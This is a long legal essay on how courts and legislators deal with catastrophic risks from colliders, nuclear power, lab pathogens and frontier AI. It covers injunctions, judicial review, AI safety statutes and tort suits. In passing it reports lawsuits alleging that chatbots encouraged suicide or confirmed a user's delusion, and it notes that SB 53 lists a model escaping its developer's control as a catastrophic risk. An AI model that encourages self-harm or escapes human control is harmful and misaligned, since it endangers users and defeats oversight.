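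Strictly, *P* is the chance of winning the lawsuit, not the chance of disaster. A claimant with a 10% chance of winning on the law would need the risk to be about nine times higher than the table shows. This correction is small compared with the differences between the rows.

Whose harm the judge counts matters much more. The formula refers to harm to the claimant. If Wagner's life is worth $5 million and the judge ignores everyone else's, Wagner gets an injunction only if he is more than 99.9% likely to be right. American judges also consider the public interest, but the law of standing requires claimants to sue over their own injuries, so it is somewhat odd to then count the deaths of everyone on Earth in their favor.

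The Supreme Court has since made the multiplication less relevant. In Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), a case about whales and naval sonar, it held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A federal judge who follows this rule will refuse to stop an unlikely disaster however bad it would be. A federal appeals court took the opposite approach in 1946, when it considered whether a coal company could remove the pillars of rock that held up a mountainside above a railway in Kentucky. The trial judge had thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but the appeal judges ruled for the railway because "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Neither rule is satisfactory for a catastrophe. The first ignores the size of the harm, and the second, read literally, would stop most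 mining and most other activities.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

All of these calculations need a probability, which usually comes from scientists who have concluded that the danger is tiny. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, pointed out a problem with such figures, which Johnson adopts. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has calculated what the chance would be if the argument is sound. The full probability is

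P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The first part of the sum is still about one in a billion, but the second is one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times what the expert reported, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A judge using either of the first two valuations in the table would refuse the injunction at one in a billion, but a judge who values a life at $5 million would grant it at one in a million.

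Scientists make mistakes. The Oxford group found that journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and the true rate of error must be far higher. It also cited a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield five megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

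The papers on collider safety also contained errors. Three theorists at CERN concluded that the Brookhaven collider was safe to run for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent showed that they had misunderstood their own calculation, which was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. A second team had put the risk below 1 in 5,000 on one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and no longer tried to say what risk was acceptable. Johnson writes that these physicists were comfortable with a 1 in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth. That is a little unfair, because the figure was an upper limit and not their estimate, but it was still odd to call a limit that high comfortable.

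The correction is weakest in its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. People often reach true conclusions by bad arguments, and a mistake in a proof that the collider is safe does not make it dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the correction in the example above adds only one in a billion to the estimated risk. Retraction statistics cannot show which figure is right, so a claimant who relies on the formula must still give some reason to think that the disaster could happen.

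Several independent safety arguments also make a fatal error less likely, since all of them would have to fail. At CERN, physicists expected any small black holes to evaporate immediately. Cosmic rays have also been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years, and certain dense stars could not have survived if small black holes were able to destroy them. Johnson is less convinced, because the main argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists thought colliders were too weak to make black holes, but in 2001 others showed that CERN's new collider might make them. In 2003 the safety case relied on evaporation, which a leading theorist questioned in 2004. By 2008 it relied on observations of eight stars. These changes look bad, but they are also what we would expect from careful people who kept looking for an argument that needed fewer assumptions.

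### Johnson's proposal

A judge can't resolve this by checking the physics. Johnson spent far longer on the subject than a judge could, and he ended up able to follow much of the argument but not to say who was right. A hearing on a preliminary injunction may take place ten days after the defendant is notified. The usual American tests for expert evidence don't help either. One is whether a theory can be tested, but the test here is the experiment that the claimant wants to stop. Another is whether the scientific community accepts the theory, but the claimant's complaint is that this community has misjudged the danger of its own work.

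Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine how far they can trust the risk assessment. They would ask how new the underlying theory is and how quickly it is changing. They would check the assessment for signs of possible mistakes, such as a long chain of assumptions or data from a single source. They would also ask whether the scientists found it difficult to express doubts at work, and whether they had a personal interest in the answer. A court can investigate these last two questions by making an organisation hand over documents and questioning its staff under oath. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that had damaged the wing.

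Johnson criticized how CERN had assessed the collider's safety. Its safety panel consisted of five of its own employees, who relied on a paper by a CERN employee and a physicist about to take up a visiting position there. Johnson writes that there would have been an enormous scandal if a drug company had approved a medicine this way. For five of the eight stars, the paper cited only one set of observations, by astronomers who had no reason to expect that anyone would use their work to decide whether the planet was safe. Johnson also quotes a CERN physicist who dismissed critics as "nuts". Johnson thought the odds of disaster were slim and took no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider, but he wanted a court to hear the evidence.

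Johnson accepts that frivolous objectors could halt any complicated experiment if judges granted an injunction whenever the science was too hard to follow. His own questions do not entirely prevent this, because they test how far an assurance of safety can be trusted, not whether anyone had a good reason to ask for one. Research at the edge of a science nearly always depends on new theory, and the few people who understand it usually have a stake in it. A frivolous objector could prove both points about almost any large laboratory.

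The German requirement would fill this gap if a court applied it first. A claimant would have to explain how the disaster could happen, with some support from scientists, before the court could examine the people who had ruled it out. This would stop most cranks, but it would also stop an outsider who was the only person to have noticed a real danger.

The objection that judges are no better at assessing scientific institutions than at physics is less convincing. Judges deal with biased witnesses all the time, and in the tyre case they found two serious errors in a risk estimate without having to work out how many people would die. Asking about conduct can also reveal things that a technical review misses. For example, outside lawyers conducted the inquiry into Chubu Electric's earthquake data.

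A judge cannot infer the probability of a disaster from the assessors' conflict of interest. CERN's assessors had a stake in the answer, but as far as anyone can tell, they were right that the collider was safe. It has been running since November 2009 without causing the feared disaster, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. An injunction based on the assessors' lack of independence would have delayed this research for no benefit, although nobody could have been certain of that beforehand.

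A court would do better to order a new assessment by outsiders, with a deadline, than to impose a ban. Kent proposes that society agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable, and that the assessment be done by experts with no stake in the experiment. Francesco Calogero, also a physicist, proposes that one team assess the danger as objectively as possible while a second tries to prove the experiment unsafe. If Wagner and Sancho had won in Hawaii, the government would have had to study the risk before going ahead, which is a similar but weaker remedy. The statute they relied on covers only federal action, so a private laboratory that needed no federal money or permit would not have to study anything.

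## Can courts make regulators act on a dangerous technology?

Wagner and Sancho wanted a court to make the US government study the collider before helping to build it. In judicial review, a claimant's chances depend on whether officials refused to regulate a danger, approved a project that creates one, or assessed the danger badly. American courts have dealt with all three kinds of complaint, and they are least willing to hear a complaint that an agency is not enforcing the law.

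### When an agency refuses to act

In the early 1980s, death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injection. They argued that nobody had tested the drugs for that purpose and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA refused, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the prisoners. The majority presumed that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency has to choose which violations deserve its limited staff and money, and that it does not use its power against anyone when it declines to act. The majority also compared the agency's choice to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

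Congress can override this presumption by requiring enforcement, as it did when it told the Secretary of Labor that he "shall" investigate complaints about union elections and sue if he finds probable cause. The justices left open what would happen if an agency wrongly believed it had no power, or adopted a policy so extreme that it abdicated its responsibilities. But they refused to consider whether a matter was important enough for judges to step in, so the size of a danger does not help a claimant at this stage. In 2023 the court added another obstacle by holding, eight to one, that Texas and Louisiana had no standing to sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

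Section 706, the American provision that lets courts compel action an agency has "unlawfully withheld", covers only discrete actions that the law requires. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set this limit in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), after an environmental group sued over off-road vehicles damaging federal land in Utah that officials had to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. The duty to protect the land set a goal but left the means to officials, and judges who enforced such goals would end up supervising an agency's daily work. Courts can enforce a deadline for writing a rule, but they can't dictate its content. A statute that merely told a regulator to keep AI safe would therefore give a claimant almost nothing to enforce.

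Massachusetts and its allies won against EPA because they were challenging a different kind of refusal under a much more favourable statute. In 1999, private organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA denied the petition in 2003. It said that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate these gases, and that even if it had the power, using it would be unwise while the science was uncertain and the president preferred voluntary programmes and diplomacy.

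The challengers won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). The majority said courts can review an agency's refusal to make rules because such refusals are less frequent than refusals to enforce them, more often turn on law, and come with a public explanation a judge can examine. The Clean Air Act also expressly allows these challenges. Under the Act, EPA "shall" set standards if, in its judgment, a pollutant from new vehicles may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare. EPA could decline only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not decide whether they do. Diplomatic concerns were irrelevant to both grounds. General uncertainty was not a sufficient reason either, although EPA could have said that the uncertainty was too profound for it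 to form any judgment.

Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were already taking its coastal land. The majority added that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". In a footnote, it cited an appeal court's view that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a claimant has to show. That footnote may be of limited help to someone suing over the risk of human extinction, because Massachusetts was also already losing land, and the court was much stricter about future harm in Clapper six years later. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that the majority had relaxed the rules for a state and that complaints of this kind belong to Congress and the president.

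The majority did not order EPA to regulate, or even to find that greenhouse gases are dangerous. EPA made that finding in December 2009, under a new president, ten years after the petition.

A petitioner can also sue if the agency never answers. In 2007 two environmental groups asked EPA to ban chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that studies had linked to harm to children's brains. The Ninth Circuit ordered EPA to respond in 2015, and in 2021 it ordered the agency either to show that the residues on food were safe or to stop allowing them. EPA then ended the use of chlorpyrifos on food crops. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023 because EPA had not properly considered keeping some uses, so the petitioners still had no lasting ban after sixteen years.

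### The endangerment finding since 2009

EPA's 2009 finding supported its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, and similar findings supported limits for power plants and the oil and gas industry. In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Harvard EELP, a law programme that tracks environmental rules, the agency argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with immediate and direct local or regional effects. It also argued that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

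When EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it also argued that the science was too uncertain, using a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the rules on open meetings, public records and balanced membership. The final repeal did not rest on the scientific argument.

EPA's reading of the Act is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Supreme Court's 2007 decision that the definition of a pollutant covers "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) adds that Congress has since built on EPA's authority and has never rejected it. But none of the five justices in the majority is still on the court. If judges accept that EPA never had the power to set the limits, a later president could not restore them without Congress, but a later EPA could decide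 that the same emissions do matter if judges accept only that they are too small to matter.

Health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published the repeal, and twenty-four states followed in March, along with cities and counties (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The challengers have also asked EPA to reconsider because it relied on technical analyses it carried out after the public comment period closed. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, 2026), and no court had given a final decision by early December (Johansson, *GHG Standards Repeal*, 2026). The 2007 victory required EPA to give lawful reasons for refusing to regulate. It led to a finding that lasted about sixteen years before a later EPA repealed it and tried to give such reasons.

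### Bacteria on potatoes

A claimant has a clearer target when an agency has approved a specific activity. In June 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, allowed two University of California scientists to apply genetically altered bacteria to potatoes, tomatoes and beans, which they hoped would make the crops more resistant to frost. NIH had approved two earlier releases of engineered organisms, but neither had gone ahead, so this would have been the first.

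NIH had banned such releases in 1976. Its environmental study that year warned that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop it after that. In 1978 NIH allowed its director to make exceptions and suggested that clearer standards would follow, but it never issued them.

Three campaign groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute Wagner and Sancho later used. On 18 May 1984, about a week before the experiment was due, a federal judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other release. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the injunction against the experiment in place until NIH completed a proper assessment. The court lifted the ban on other releases as too broad, but warned that it would stop any other experiment that NIH had reviewed just as poorly.

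The judges ruled against NIH because it had given little attention to whether the bacteria would spread, even though its own earlier study had identified that danger. They quoted a congressional report that called the danger a "low probability, high consequence risk", but they did not estimate the probability or find that the bacteria were dangerous.

The experiment started about three years late. By then EPA had begun to regulate such tests, and in March 1986 a federal court upheld its permit for one of them, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The university's scientists planted their potatoes in April 1987, and the feared damage did not occur. The absence of damage does not make the injunction a mistake, since NIH could have avoided it by writing an adequate assessment in 1983.

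The same campaigners had less success against the US Army, which wanted to renovate a laboratory in Utah where it could test biological agents in the air. Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985) recounts that the judge found the Army's assessment of the building "conclusory", but did not require the Army to study tests it was only contemplating. This limits what environmental review can do about a new technology, because a laboratory's most dangerous use may be one that nobody proposes until after it is built.

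### Once the agency has studied the danger

Judges are much less likely to intervene when an agency has considered a risk and found it acceptable. In Vermont Yankee v Natural Resources Defense Council (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed an appeal court that had rejected a rule on nuclear waste because opponents had too little chance to test the evidence. It held that judges generally cannot make agencies follow procedures that Congress has not required, and that they cannot use judicial review to reopen Congress's decision to try nuclear power.

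The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in Baltimore Gas & Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council (1983). For licensing purposes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had assumed that permanently buried waste would never leak. The NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainty of this assumption, and the justices accepted the assumption. They said that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

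This rule gives an agency the most freedom where its predictions are least reliable, on the grounds that a judge's predictions would be worse. A judge could accept that and still want someone other than the agency to check the work, as Kent proposed for particle colliders. Vermont Yankee makes that difficult, because ordering an agency to hire independent assessors would probably add a procedure that Congress never required. An American judge can still tell an agency that its study overlooked something and send it back.

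### Harm that somebody else would cause

Many feared catastrophes involve someone deliberately misusing a technology. American appeals courts disagree about whether an agency must study that possibility before it approves a project.

In San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v NRC (2006), a Californian group objected to a new storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The NRC had refused to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review. It argued that an attack was too far removed from the decision to grant a licence, that nobody could calculate the probability, that the law no longer required a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was unsuitable for discussing security secrets. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four arguments. It thought that calling terrorism remote and speculative was inconsistent with the NRC's "top to bottom" review of its own defences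 against terrorist attacks.

The Ninth Circuit also held that the NRC did not need a numerical probability to study the likely methods of attack, the plant's weak points and the effects of a release. The NRC already did such studies without one elsewhere. This reasoning is useful for any danger that experts take seriously but cannot quantify, including the misuse of engineered pathogens or AI. An agency that tests AI models for their ability to help terrorists would struggle to call the same danger speculative when it approves a project. But even the Ninth Circuit does not always require an agency to study a catastrophic danger. In 1988 it let the Air Force build an emergency radio network without studying nuclear war, because it thought the connection between the network and a war was too weak.

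In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2009), New Jersey wanted the NRC to study the effects of a terrorist airstrike on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing its licence for another twenty years. The Third Circuit held that the effects of an attack were too speculative and remote for the new licence to count as their cause. *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), a post on the Californian environmental law blog Legal Planet, criticised the judges for ignoring NEPA's purposes.

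The Californian group won less than it may have hoped. The NRC wrote a further assessment in 2007 and concluded that an attack would have no significant environmental effect. The Ninth Circuit upheld that conclusion in 2011.

### Two recent changes in American law

Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County (2025) has made environmental challenges harder to win. Federal officials had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of north-eastern Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeal court found that they had not said enough about the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part disagreed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that judges owe agencies substantial deference over the scope of a study. He held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable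 ones, and that a flawed study does not automatically invalidate an approval.

The decision probably favours the Third Circuit's view of terrorism. It would also defeat most attempts to use environmental review against AI. If a company needed a federal permit for a data centre, officials might have to study its effects on land and water, but they could almost certainly ignore what the models trained there might do. The residents in Sabs's story about a chip factory would be very unlikely to win with that argument in an American federal court. Earlier that year, the White House had also withdrawn general rules that told agencies to consider catastrophic effects, even improbable ones, if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

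In Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For the previous forty years, they had accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Judges still defer to an agency's factual findings, predictions and policy choices unless these are arbitrary. Congress can still give an agency discretion, in which case judges check only that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion.

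Judges can therefore disagree with a regulator about whether an old statute covers AI, but must largely accept its judgment of how dangerous AI is. Their freedom to disagree about the statute will probably help companies more often than campaigners, because a regulator that wants to control a new technology quickly has to rely on general words in old laws. But it can also help campaigners, as when EPA gets no deference for its new claim that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases.

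### Precaution in the EU courts

In 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to livestock to make them grow faster. Governments feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, challenged the ban. It had strong evidence, because the EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country whose concerns it had examined.

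In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), the court now called the General Court upheld the ban. The judges held that politicians could depart from the committee's advice if they gave reasons and had scientific evidence of comparable quality. Politicians could act before the danger was certain, but they needed as thorough a risk assessment as possible, and they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk or insist on zero risk. The judges would overturn the politicians' assessment only for a manifest error or a misuse of power.

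Under this test, an EU restriction on frontier AI would have a good chance of surviving a developer's challenge if officials could cite experiments or incidents, rather than only the theoretical possibility of extinction. As in the German collider case, the danger must be more than conjecture, but here the government uses the evidence to defend a precaution it wants to take.

It's harder to force the EU to take a precaution. Sweden managed it in 2015, when the General Court ruled that the European Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by the December 2013 deadline. As a member state, Sweden didn't have to show a personal stake. But an individual who challenges general EU legislation usually has to show that it affects him or her differently from everyone else, which is especially hard when the danger threatens all of humanity.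 In 2021 the EU's highest court dismissed a climate claim by families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji because they hadn't shown this.

### Who can enforce the AI safety laws?

American state legislators introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Most had nothing to do with catastrophes, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address them, as does the EU's AI Act. All three laws apply their main safety duties to developers of the most capable models and assign public officials to enforce those duties.

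| Law | Main safety duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | State attorney general | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

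The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. It can also demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have a model withdrawn from the market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but those rules are separate from the duties on the largest general-purpose models.

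The Commission doesn't have to do any of this. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert. Ordinary people can complain to national authorities about AI systems that break the rules. Under EU data protection law, someone who complains to a national authority can take the authority to court if it fails to deal with the complaint. The AI Act gives complainants no equivalent right. Someone who thought the Commission was ignoring a dangerous model would have to persuade the EU courts to hear the case, and would face the same difficulty as the families.

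SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers disasters far smaller than mass death. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also come from one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks and must follow them. A judge in an enforcement case can compare what a company promised with what it did, which is much easier than deciding how dangerous its model is. But a vague framework contains fewer promises that a company could break. The law lets employees themselves sue only if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

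In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A judge might have had to decide what risk is unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

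A citizen who wanted either attorney general to sue a developer would have to use political pressure. Heckler v Chaney applies only to federal agencies, but state judges also generally let prosecutors and attorneys general decide which cases to bring.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. A court would have to find the statute unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law. Congress could create such a conflict by passing a law.

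Legislators who want courts to make an inactive regulator act could follow the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue EPA for failing to perform a duty over which it has no discretion. A federal AI law could, for example, require an agency to inspect a developer within 30 days of a serious incident and allow anyone to sue if it did not. Under the Utah wilderness decision, a judge could enforce that duty without knowing how dangerous the model was. But the claimant would still need to show an injury to have standing, and a missed inspection does not by itself injure anyone.

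## What can tort law do before and after a catastrophe?

A tort claimant can sue without waiting for a regulator to act or for legislators to foresee a danger. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern many frontier AI risks in the United States until there is more regulation. Claimants can occasionally get an injunction against a threatened harm, usually by alleging a nuisance, but most tort claims begin with an injury. Tort law therefore helps prevent accidents mainly by making people fear having to pay damages.

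### What the claimant has to prove

In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused an injury by that failure. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of the accident it would have prevented, and *L* is the loss. Suppose a laboratory could spend $500,000 on air filters and so remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion outbreak. The expected loss is $1 million, so the laboratory is negligent if it doesn't buy them. Judges rarely give jurors the formula. California's standard instruction simply asks what a reasonably careful person would have done.

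Negligence covers almost any kind of careless conduct. A developer could be liable for letting thieves copy a dangerous model, or for losing control of one that it used only inside the company. But the victim must also show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim would have to prove that the test would have led the developer to fix the model, which is hard when nobody fully understands why the model behaved as it did.

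Under products liability, the seller of a defective product can sometimes be liable without proof of carelessness. A chatbot that encourages suicide probably has a defective design, since the fault is in the whole product line rather than in one badly made copy. But as Ramakrishnan notes, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Products liability would rarely apply to a laboratory that leaks a virus, because the laboratory hasn't sold anything. It also usually wouldn't apply to an AI developer whose model was stolen or kept in-house.

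Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would avoid both problems. To decide whether an activity qualifies, American courts commonly weigh six factors published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. The factors are how likely the activity is to cause harm, how great the harm would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. A laboratory that made a flu virus more contagious without adequate containment would be a strong candidate for strict liability.

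An AI developer would be a weaker candidate for strict liability. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so a developer could argue that its customer's use created the danger. The American Law Institute's newer test also excludes activities in common use, and developing powerful models is becoming more common. This exclusion makes little sense for catastrophic risk, because a model that can design a virus is no less dangerous when several companies have similar models.

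### The chatbot cases

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case proceed but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

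Judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true in this kind of ruling, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI caused the death. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that Adam was already mentally ill. In another case against OpenAI, a murdered woman's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed her son's delusion that she was plotting to kill him.

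State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection statutes without having been injured themselves. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for its AI summaries of hospital records. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Other states have since sued OpenAI. The Texas settlement set no precedent, but Judge Conway let Garcia's own claim under Florida's consumer statute go ahead.

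The families in these cases can name the person who died and produce the conversations. A claimant who alleged that a model helped a terrorist design a virus might have neither the conversations nor any way to tell which model the terrorist used. Consumer law may be more useful against catastrophic risk because a company can mislead its customers about safety before its product hurts anyone, although a company that describes a dangerous model honestly has not misled them.

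### Covid-19 and the duty to everyone

A group of New York cases is the closest that tort claimants have come to suing over a global catastrophe. In October 2022, Kathleen McKinniss and seven others, most of them representing people who had died, sued EcoHealth Alliance and several individuals. EcoHealth had received federal money in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The claimants alleged that EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, and the virologist Ralph Baric had created the Covid-19 virus at the institute and negligently released it.

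Judge Sherri Eisenpress dismissed all thirteen claims in September 2023. On strict liability, she wrote that scientific research does not carry a high risk of injury or threaten great harm, and that a laboratory is an appropriate place for it. She considered coronavirus research extremely valuable. She also reasoned that care could eliminate the risk, because the claimants themselves said that reasonable care would have prevented the release. She refused to reconsider in *Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court.

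This reasoning is weak because she assessed "scientific research" as a single activity. That category includes both breeding fruit flies and making a virus more contagious, and only the second could start a pandemic. Her point about reasonable care also goes too far. Most people who claim strict liability also claim negligence in case the strict liability claim fails, and claiming negligence nearly always involves saying that care would have prevented the accident. If saying so counted as an admission against the strict liability claim, hardly anyone could win on strict liability.

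LASST worried that later judges would read the decision as ruling out strict liability for any research, however dangerous. It prepared an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments) with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the biologist Alina Chan and the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. They argued that laboratory accidents are more common than the judge thought, that new technology is making them more likely, and that the dangers of some work on pandemic pathogens almost certainly outweigh the benefits. LASST wanted the appeal court to let future judges decide on strict liability according to the facts of each research project. This did not require the claimants to win, and LASST took no position on where Covid-19 came from.

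In *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), four judges of the New York Appellate Division refused permission to file the brief, without giving reasons, so the court never considered those arguments. The judges also declined the claimants' request to take notice of additional material.

LASST did get a brief before a federal appeals court in a similar case, brought by a woman whose husband had died of Covid-19. The Second Circuit nevertheless upheld the dismissal of her suit in *Heath v. EcoHealth All* (2025). She had alleged only that EcoHealth funded coronavirus research, and her own complaint said EcoHealth had no control over the Wuhan institute. The judges added, much as Judge Eisenpress had, that biomedical research is common and valuable and that reasonable care could eliminate its risk. Their decision is not binding precedent.

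Two weeks later, another group of claimants lost in the New York Appellate Division's *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). The court rejected strict liability on the narrower ground that EcoHealth's own conduct had to be abnormally dangerous, and funding a laboratory it did not control was not. That leaves room for a claim against a laboratory that itself lets a virus escape, which is roughly the kind of claim LASST wanted to protect. The New York Court of Appeals declined to hear an appeal in *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026), leaving the decision in place.

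The Golden court rejected the negligence claim because EcoHealth owed the claimants no specific duty, and a "general duty to society" was not enough. It rejected the public nuisance claim because a private claimant must suffer a different kind of injury from everyone else, and the virus had injured everyone in the same way. New York judges require a specific duty partly to protect defendants from unlimited liability to an indefinite number of people. This requirement is sensible for an ordinary business, but for an activity that could kill millions, it means that a larger disaster gives each victim a weaker claim.

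### When the damage is larger than the company

Japanese law makes a reactor operator strictly liable for nuclear damage, without limit, but it required TEPCO to hold only 120 billion yen in insurance or other security for the Fukushima plant. Compensation has since passed ten trillion yen. The government had to take control of the company and finance the payments.

To show how limited assets weaken a company's reason to take care, Ramakrishnan imagines an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The risk is 2% with no safety programme, and the developer can choose among three programmes that reduce it. The table shows what each would cost the developer, assuming it would lose all its assets if it were liable for a disaster.

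| Safety programme | Price | Risk | Expected damage to everyone | Developer's expected cost if liable | Developer's cost if not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

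The comprehensive programme would be better for society than the advanced one, since spending an extra $150 million prevents another $800 million of expected damage. But under strict liability, a purely selfish developer chooses the basic programme because its total cost to the developer is only $60 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a careful developer can escape liability. He is right about the advanced programme. If a court would accept it as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and need not fear bankruptcy, which is cheaper than the basic programme with liability. But his own numbers do not support his claim that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. If only that programme counts as reasonable care, the developer has to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would rather buy the basic one and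 risk being sued. Negligence therefore only partly solves the problem of limited assets.

Insurance would make more money available, and an insurer might refuse to cover developers that did not let it inspect their safety work. American reactor owners must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and in return Congress has capped the owners' liability at that amount. Some insurers, however, are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let them exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general business cover.

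### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

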